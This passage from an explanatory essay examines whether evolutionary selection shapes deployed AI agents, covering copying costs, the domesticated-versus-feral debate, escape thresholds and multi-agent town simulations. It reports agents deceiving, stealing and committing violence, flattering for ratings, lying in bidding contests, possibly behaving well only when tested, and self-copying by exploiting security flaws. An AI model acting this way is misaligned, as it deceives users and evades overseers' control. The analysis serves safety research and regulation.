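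Hintze concludes that evolving populations of good copies is currently infeasible. That is right for a hobbyist or a small research group, but a large company could train all 100 models in a generation at once. At the rental price above, 16 generations of 100 would cost roughly $0.8 million to $1.6 million. Each generation would probably be less capable than the last unless selection or genuine data made up for the loss. The most capable models would cost far more to copy because they are many times larger and have much more knowledge to pass on.

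Models small enough to reproduce with little compute also cannot yet design a replicator. Hintze asked nine flagship models to write an inherited text, and five wrote one that worked for at least two generations. The smallest of these five had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. All of Hintze's lineages therefore began with a designed ancestor. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) study the alternative in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, where self-replication emerges among simple programs and evolves together with their ability to do something useful.

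The cost estimates apply only to offspring that learn from scratch. Hintze suggests that a model could instead copy its weights exactly and then train the copy briefly on an inherited collection of texts, with mutations in the texts creating variation between lineages. This would avoid most of the cost and keep the parent's knowledge largely intact. Hintze did not test the idea and knows of no experiment in which such a collection was inherited, mutated and selected.

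## How far the results carry over to deployed agents

Whether the experiments' results apply to deployed agents depends on how people copy, change and discard those agents, and on whether people keep control of the copying. Nobody has written one rule that decides which deployed agents survive.

### Domesticated or feral

In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs became meek because owners killed those that attacked people, or refused to breed from them. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness depends on a narrower idea, blind selection, in which nobody chooses the traits. They call a population domesticated while humans control its reproduction and feral once it reproduces without them. By this standard, present AI is domesticated,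 because people decide which systems to build, approve and release.

This definition is about control, not temperament. A targeting system that an army bred to be as deadly as possible would be domesticated and very dangerous, and Boudry and Friederich warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". Accuracy in the token market also collapsed under a rule that people had written.

*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by Boudry, quotes at length the objections of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who think the comparison with domestication is too reassuring. Anyone can download an open-weight model or an agent template, modify it cheaply and pass it on, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Even if a company selects for docility, platforms that use its model may favour whatever holds users' attention or gets past filters.

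Boudry answers that domestication has usually involved many breeders. Thousands of people with different wishes produced dog breeds, and such variety makes AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type. When someone breeds an AI system to be addictive, the harm comes from that person's intentions, as with cigarettes.

The point about variety holds only if the breeders want different things. If most buyers want cheap and fast answers, thousands of separate choices will favor the same traits. Selection can also change traits that nobody meant to change. Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed without intending to, by keeping the animals they like best. A buyer who prefers short answers may change an agent's accuracy in the same way.

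The two sides also disagree about whether selecting for intelligence weakens control. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which developers have improved for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent with a browser and a bank account can act in ways its developer never considered.

Boudry condensed these arguments into a commentary, "Domesticated, not feral", and Müller and colleagues published their reply in July 2026. They repeat that breeders can test only outward behaviour, which limits the breeders' chance of finding rare failures. For example, an agent with a fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of passing a test of 1,000 tasks. If customers then give its copies a million tasks a day, the fault will appear about 100 times a day.

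Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes the point but notes that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a faulty dog can hurt only the people near it, while every copy of a faulty agent has the same fault. Still, a fault spreads if it accompanies something buyers like or leads to more copies of the agent, not because testers miss it. Rare failures are therefore a good reason to distrust tests, but not evidence that selection is making agents selfish.

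Boudry argues that a Darwinian explanation of deception would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass their deceptiveness on to their copies. Most of the experiments do not meet this standard. Müller and his co-authors think the origin of deception matters less than what it makes possible. An agent that learned to deceive during training could use deception to gain influence over people and eventually to copy itself. They cite reports of AI systems that replicated without explicit prompting, and of others that copied themselves by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities.

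Both sides would prohibit the release of self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close present systems are to uncontrolled evolution, and laboratory experiments can't settle that question.

### Turning the distinction into thresholds

Rana and Singh, who called for measurable thresholds, list five properties that regulators should assess in a deployed system:

- whether the system can replicate or start new instances by itself;
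- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters (small add-ons to a model's weights) persist and pass to later versions;
- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting, further training or merging models;
- whether rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, sales or evasion of controls favour some variants;
- whether it can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services, robots or institutions.

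The arithmetic market combines prompt inheritance, rewriting and selection, but its agents cannot start copies of themselves and can do little except submit an answer. A regulator who checked only for Lewontin's conditions would classify the market as evolvable and miss these limits, which are why it poses little danger.

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing where each prompt, memory, tool library and adapter came from. Their conditions for release include that agents cannot buy cloud computing independently or deploy themselves unsupervised, and that the developer has signed all variants and can revoke them. These conditions are sensible, but none of them sets a numerical limit.

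One number that regulators could calculate from lineage records is *R*, the average number of surviving copies that an agent starts without a person's approval. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections. When *R* is below 1, every unapproved lineage eventually dies out, and its expected size, including the founder, is

1 / (1 − *R*)

An *R* of 0.5 gives an average of two agents, and an *R* of 0.9 gives ten. At 1 or above, the average has no limit.

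This also helps in judging the warning from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it. Imperfect control can work, but it has to start early. Suppose each uncontrolled agent tries to copy itself 20 times and defenders delete 99% of the copies, so *R* is 0.2. One escaped agent and its descendants then attempt an average of 25 copies in total before they die out. If one copy in 10,000 carries a change that protects it from deletion, the chance that such a copy appears is about 0.25%. If the defenders wait until 10,000 agents are loose, they should expect about 25 such copies.

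Boudry is less worried about what would follow an escape. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a catastrophe. But he and Friederich cite most computer viruses as an example of replication with no source of variation. Because people write the new versions, the history of malware is better evidence about contests between programmers than about programs that adapt by themselves.

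### What passes from one version to the next

In most of the experiments, agents inherited a prompt while the base model stayed the same, but a company that sells an agent can change the prompt, the model or both. O'Reilly's *Why open source matters for AI* cites technologist Drew Breunig's observation that each new version of the leading models moves more of a product's behaviour out of text that people can edit and into the weights. If so, influence over what agents do will keep shifting from evolved prompts to the companies that train the models.

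Rana and Singh describe Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents while it runs. Whatever the agent saves could pass to another agent without anyone retraining a model.

In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) treats the whole trained model as the organism. Training counts as the organism's development, and reproduction happens when developers fine-tune a model, train a successor on its output, or reuse its data and methods. Models form a Darwinian population if successors inherit much of their structure, differ from one another, and are more likely to have successors of their own when they perform well.

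Dalla Riva showed this with very small models trained on computer code. Each model inherited part of its training recipe, the share of training code that kept its brackets. A model had more descendants if it predicted valid code better than the same code with its brackets shuffled. Over 25 generations, the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89. Selection can therefore act on how people train a model as well as on a prompt, although the researcher again set the selection rule.

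Dalla Riva thinks the theory's assumptions are more plausible for small laboratory populations than for the commercial market. The theory still holds if engineers improve models deliberately or borrow from rivals, as long as they all pursue the same goal. It fails if the demands on models change quickly, if a model's success depends strongly on which others are in use, or if engineers change the goal itself.

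Eric Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, argues that developers select parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than whole AI systems. A product may also consist of dozens of models that run briefly for one task, with no lasting individual that could survive or die.

Because of this disagreement, the claim that AI systems are "evolving to flatter" is ambiguous unless it specifies the population. Suppose a company retrains its model to flatter users because flattering replies received higher ratings. If the population consists of possible replies, as in Soubki and colleagues' analysis, this is selection. If it consists of prompts that run on the model, the increase in flattery belongs to the transmission term, since it happened without any prompt leaving more copies. If it consists of models, one lineage has changed, and selection begins only when customers or developers choose that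 model over others.

Drexler's point is strongest when companies discard a model but keep the methods that produced it. It is weaker when someone copies a complete agent, with its prompt, memory and tools, because the parts then succeed or fail together. The prompt experiments apply best to agents copied this way.

### Whether anyone checks the work

The token market paid for wrong answers, and clients in the bidding contests never learned when a supplier had missed a deadline. Few real customers would probably pay for wrong answers or fail to notice a missed deadline.

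A simple calculation shows what matters. Suppose careful work costs an agent's owner *k* more than careless work, customers check a share *c* of the results, and a customer who finds careless work withdraws future business worth *F*. Careful agents earn more if

*cF* > *k*

If careful work costs 3 units more and a lost customer is worth 100, customers need to check just over 3% of results for careful work to be more profitable. If a lost customer is worth only 10, they need to check more than 30%. Selection for careless work is therefore most likely where customers buy once, or where checking costs nearly as much as doing the work. Poor work is easier to detect in programming, where customers can run tests, than in medicine, where a patient may never find out that the advice was poor.

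Boudry believes incentives mostly favour good behaviour. Companies, regulators and consumers want obedient and helpful AI systems, and laboratories respond to deceptive behaviour by training against it in the next release. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools, and that models have scored better on alignment tests over time.

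Those scores are some evidence for domestication, but a model could score better either by becoming more honest or by learning to recognise the test. Telling these apart requires examining how the model behaves when it is not being tested. Müller and his co-authors also note that a market can reward a company for releasing a product quickly at the expense of safety, in which case *F* may be small until something goes badly wrong.

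### Agents in mixed company

Most populations in the experiments ran on a single base model, whereas a deployed agent may deal with agents from several companies. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations in five simulated towns. Each town had ten agents with the same ten roles, and the simulation lasted 15 days. The agents could talk, vote and trade. They could also hit one another, steal and set fire to buildings, although this was against the rules. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it.

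Four of the towns each used one model, and the fifth mixed all four. The table gives the share of actions that were violent acts, thefts or arson.

| Model | Town with one model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The change in Grok is the most striking. The three Grok agents in the mixed town committed ten violations in 2,277 actions, compared with about 105 expected at the all-Grok town's rate. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained them. One of the researchers says in Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve* that acts spread from agent to agent, so hugs lead to more hugs and crimes to more crimes. Agents that copied their neighbours in this way would behave differently among different neighbours.

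Chance and individual differences could also explain some of it. The mixed town's three Gemini agents had violation rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%. Agents on the same model can thus differ by a factor of more than ten, which makes three Grok agents a small sample. The three Grok agents also held only some of the ten roles that Grok agents filled in the all-Grok town. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw the same broad outcomes, but their figures come from one run of each.

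The evidence that badly behaved agents made Claude behave worse is much weaker. Emergence AI's own account, *Emergence World*, describes Claude agents that adopted "coercive tactics like intimidation and theft", but in the paper the two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent.

The deception counts run against the idea that Claude agents were honest until they met other models. The researchers confirmed 18 cases of deception in the all-Claude town, the most in any town. Almost all were by agents who begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none. In the mixed town, they confirmed 12 cases, none by a Claude agent. That absence might be luck, since two Claude agents deceiving at the all-Claude town's rate would have produced only between three and four cases.

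The towns do not show evolution, because no town gained a resident and so no agent passed anything on to a copy. Residents could vote to create new agents, and those in the mixed town approved one called Lux, but it never appeared. Deaths could still change a town's average behaviour by removing some kinds of agent more than others. According to Emergence AI, crime in the mixed town levelled off when seven of its ten agents died. It may have levelled off because of which agents were left, rather than because the agents developed self-restraint, a possible cause suggested in the paper.

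In the evolution experiments, success among agents on the same model may not predict success in a mixed market. Group size also matters, as the imitation study showed.

### Population size and turnover

Companies may run millions of copies of an agent, but identical copies add no variation. If a company updates them all at once, they are closer to one individual than to a million. A market with five such companies therefore has a population of about five, smaller than the 12 agents in the Donor Game.

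Customised agents could form a much larger population. If 10,000 businesses each adapt a template and borrow from whichever competitor seems most successful, small advantages could spread even if random drift would overwhelm them in a laboratory population of 20. The effective population size would still be much smaller than 10,000 if most businesses copied the same few leaders.

The speed of turnover also depends on whether prompts or models are evolving. The arithmetic market's 25 rounds would take under a month if businesses revised their prompts daily, but 25 generations would take more than 12 years if a company replaced its model every six months. Retraining a successor costs much more than editing a prompt, as the work on self-reproducing models shows, so prompts could go through many generations before the model is replaced. Each new model might then undo some of the prompts' gains,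 because it would respond to them differently.

Boudry and Friederich also note that AI developers share improvements across lineages. In the arithmetic market, an agent inherits its whole prompt from one parent, so a harmful feature can spread along with a useful one, but in a real market, a business can copy a rival's good idea and leave out the rest. This should weaken the kind of hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues observed. Selective copying does not help when two traits have a common cause, as short answers and wrong answers did in the token market.

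Sharing also speeds up the spread of whatever people want to copy, whether useful or harmful. Boudry and Friederich conclude that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages become tangled. This is true of selection among separate lineages, but individual prompts, tools or techniques could still spread by selection from one lineage to another, much as genes spread between species of bacteria.

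### Agents that recognise the game

Agents in the Donor Game were told that the richer half would survive, while those in the arithmetic market were told nothing about the payment rule. Deployed agents fall between these two cases, because their instructions often state a goal, such as more sales, and their training text includes a lot about how companies choose and replace AI systems.

Boudry doubts that alarming behaviour in tests reveals much about a model's aims. He cites Séb Krier's observation that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, just as it will declare its love in a romance. An agent told that only the richest survive may likewise play a ruthless competitor. It may also repeat the textbook answer from research on donation games.

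An experimenter can test for this by changing the story and the payoffs separately. In some runs, the agents would play the Donor Game as a dispute between farms over irrigation, with the payoffs unchanged. In others, the description would stay the same, but each gift would lose half its value before reaching the recipient, so that giving makes the group poorer. If agents remain generous in these runs, they are probably responding to the description. If they adapt to the payoffs under both descriptions, the result is more likely to carry over to situations that textbooks don't cover.

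A result can still be relevant to deployed agents when the agents in the experiment recognized the scenario. A deployed sales agent may also face a situation that resembles a story about a ruthless salesman. If it then acts ruthlessly, its customers lose money whether or not it is playing a role.

An agent that understands how people choose among AI systems could also behave well only while they are choosing. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is circular, because an agent would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness. They are right that the argument doesn't explain how selfishness could first evolve. But the bidding agents lied in most sessions before they had revised anything, so selection might only have to preserve deceptive tendencies that came from training.

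### What people copy and what they pay for

The best field evidence on copying is about models that people publish. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and adapt one another's work. They used the models' descriptions and other records to link adapted models to their parents, then compared traits such as licence and language.

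Related models resembled one another, so traits are inherited. But two models adapted from the same parent tended to be more like each other than like the parent. If changes were random, the siblings would differ more from each other than from the parent, because each would have changed in its own way. Laufer and his co-authors conclude that the mutations are fast and directed. Licences tended to become more permissive, and models that had supported several languages tended to become English-only.

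These trends look like mutation bias on a large scale, since thousands of developers made similar changes when they adapted a model. To measure selection, a researcher would also have to compare the number of descendants of models with and without a trait. The study shows that the family trees needed for this comparison can exist outside a laboratory, at least for published models.

Traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to models from many companies, provides partial evidence about switching and prices. OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published an analysis of this traffic in late 2025. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with less than 1% more use. Many users tried a new model and soon left, while some groups of early adopters stayed for months.

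If buyers in general care so little about price, selection for cheap answers is weaker than in the token market. But the figure compares different models, and the expensive ones may attract users because they are better, so it does not show what would happen if one company doubled its price. Sellers that charge a fixed monthly fee also have reasons to save tokens, whatever their customers prefer.

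The loyalty of the users who stayed also affects how well the imitation study's results carry over to deployed agents, because loyalty slows the spread of a more profitable strategy. That strategy may not take over before the next model is released.

Neither source tracks prompts or skills, which are what most of the experiments evolve. Measuring selection among prompts and skills would require the records that the Price equation needs. LinkedIn's system for evolving customer-support prompts must hold some of these records. Rana and Singh's proposal would make such records routine for high-impact agents, although companies might resist publishing them.

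### Predicting evolution outside the flask

Microbiologists have faced the problem of whether lab results carry over for much longer. Evolution can be surprisingly repeatable, and Michael Desai suggests in *Unifying theories in high-dimensional biophysics* that the vast number of possible genotypes may itself produce predictable patterns. Antibiotic resistance is a good test because hospitals record what evolves in patients.

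In 2002, Miriam Barlow and Barry Hall reported a successful test of whether laboratory evolution matches natural evolution. They introduced random mutations into the gene for TEM-1, an enzyme that lets bacteria destroy penicillin, and selected for resistance to newer drugs, producing ten independently evolved versions. Nine changes to the enzyme had arisen more than once in natural bacteria that resist those drugs. Seven of the nine also arose more than once in the laboratory. This was a demanding test of the method, though not a forecast, because the natural changes were already known.

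Laboratory evolution failed to predict how resistance to vancomycin would arise in hospitals. In the 1950s, researchers grew staphylococci repeatedly in the presence of the drug, and the bacteria became only a few times more resistant. The same treatment with penicillin increased resistance enormously. Doctors used vancomycin for about 30 years with little trouble. In the late 1980s, hospitals in Europe began to report highly resistant enterococci, a different group of bacteria. These carried genes that changed the part of the cell wall to which vancomycin binds, and the genes could move between bacteria. In 2002, doctors in Michigan found a staphylococcus that had acquired them.

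The early experiments were right about what staphylococci could do through their own mutations, but they left out the other bacteria from which staphylococci could obtain a solution that had already evolved. Barlow and Hall succeeded because changes to a single gene were enough, and their method could produce those changes.

Experiments with language model agents have similar limits. If a researcher varies a prompt using the same model as a company, and rewards what the company's customers reward, the results may be a fair guide to how that company's prompts will change. A population in which one model rewrites everything is more like the flask of staphylococci, because it cannot acquire a tool from a competitor's agent, a trick a user posted online, or a new base model. If such an experiment produces no dangerous variant, that is weak evidence that none will appear in deployed agents.

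The laboratory routine can also affect the results. *Beware batch culture* uses simulated evolution to examine the practice of growing bacteria in a batch of food and then transferring them to a fresh one, as Lenski's group does every day. It predicts that the resulting cycles of plenty and scarcity help a population split into different types. In the arithmetic market, the starting money and the timing of payments affect how long an unprofitable agent lasts and how many copies it can leave before it fails. A researcher who wanted to use this market to predict a real one would need to vary both.
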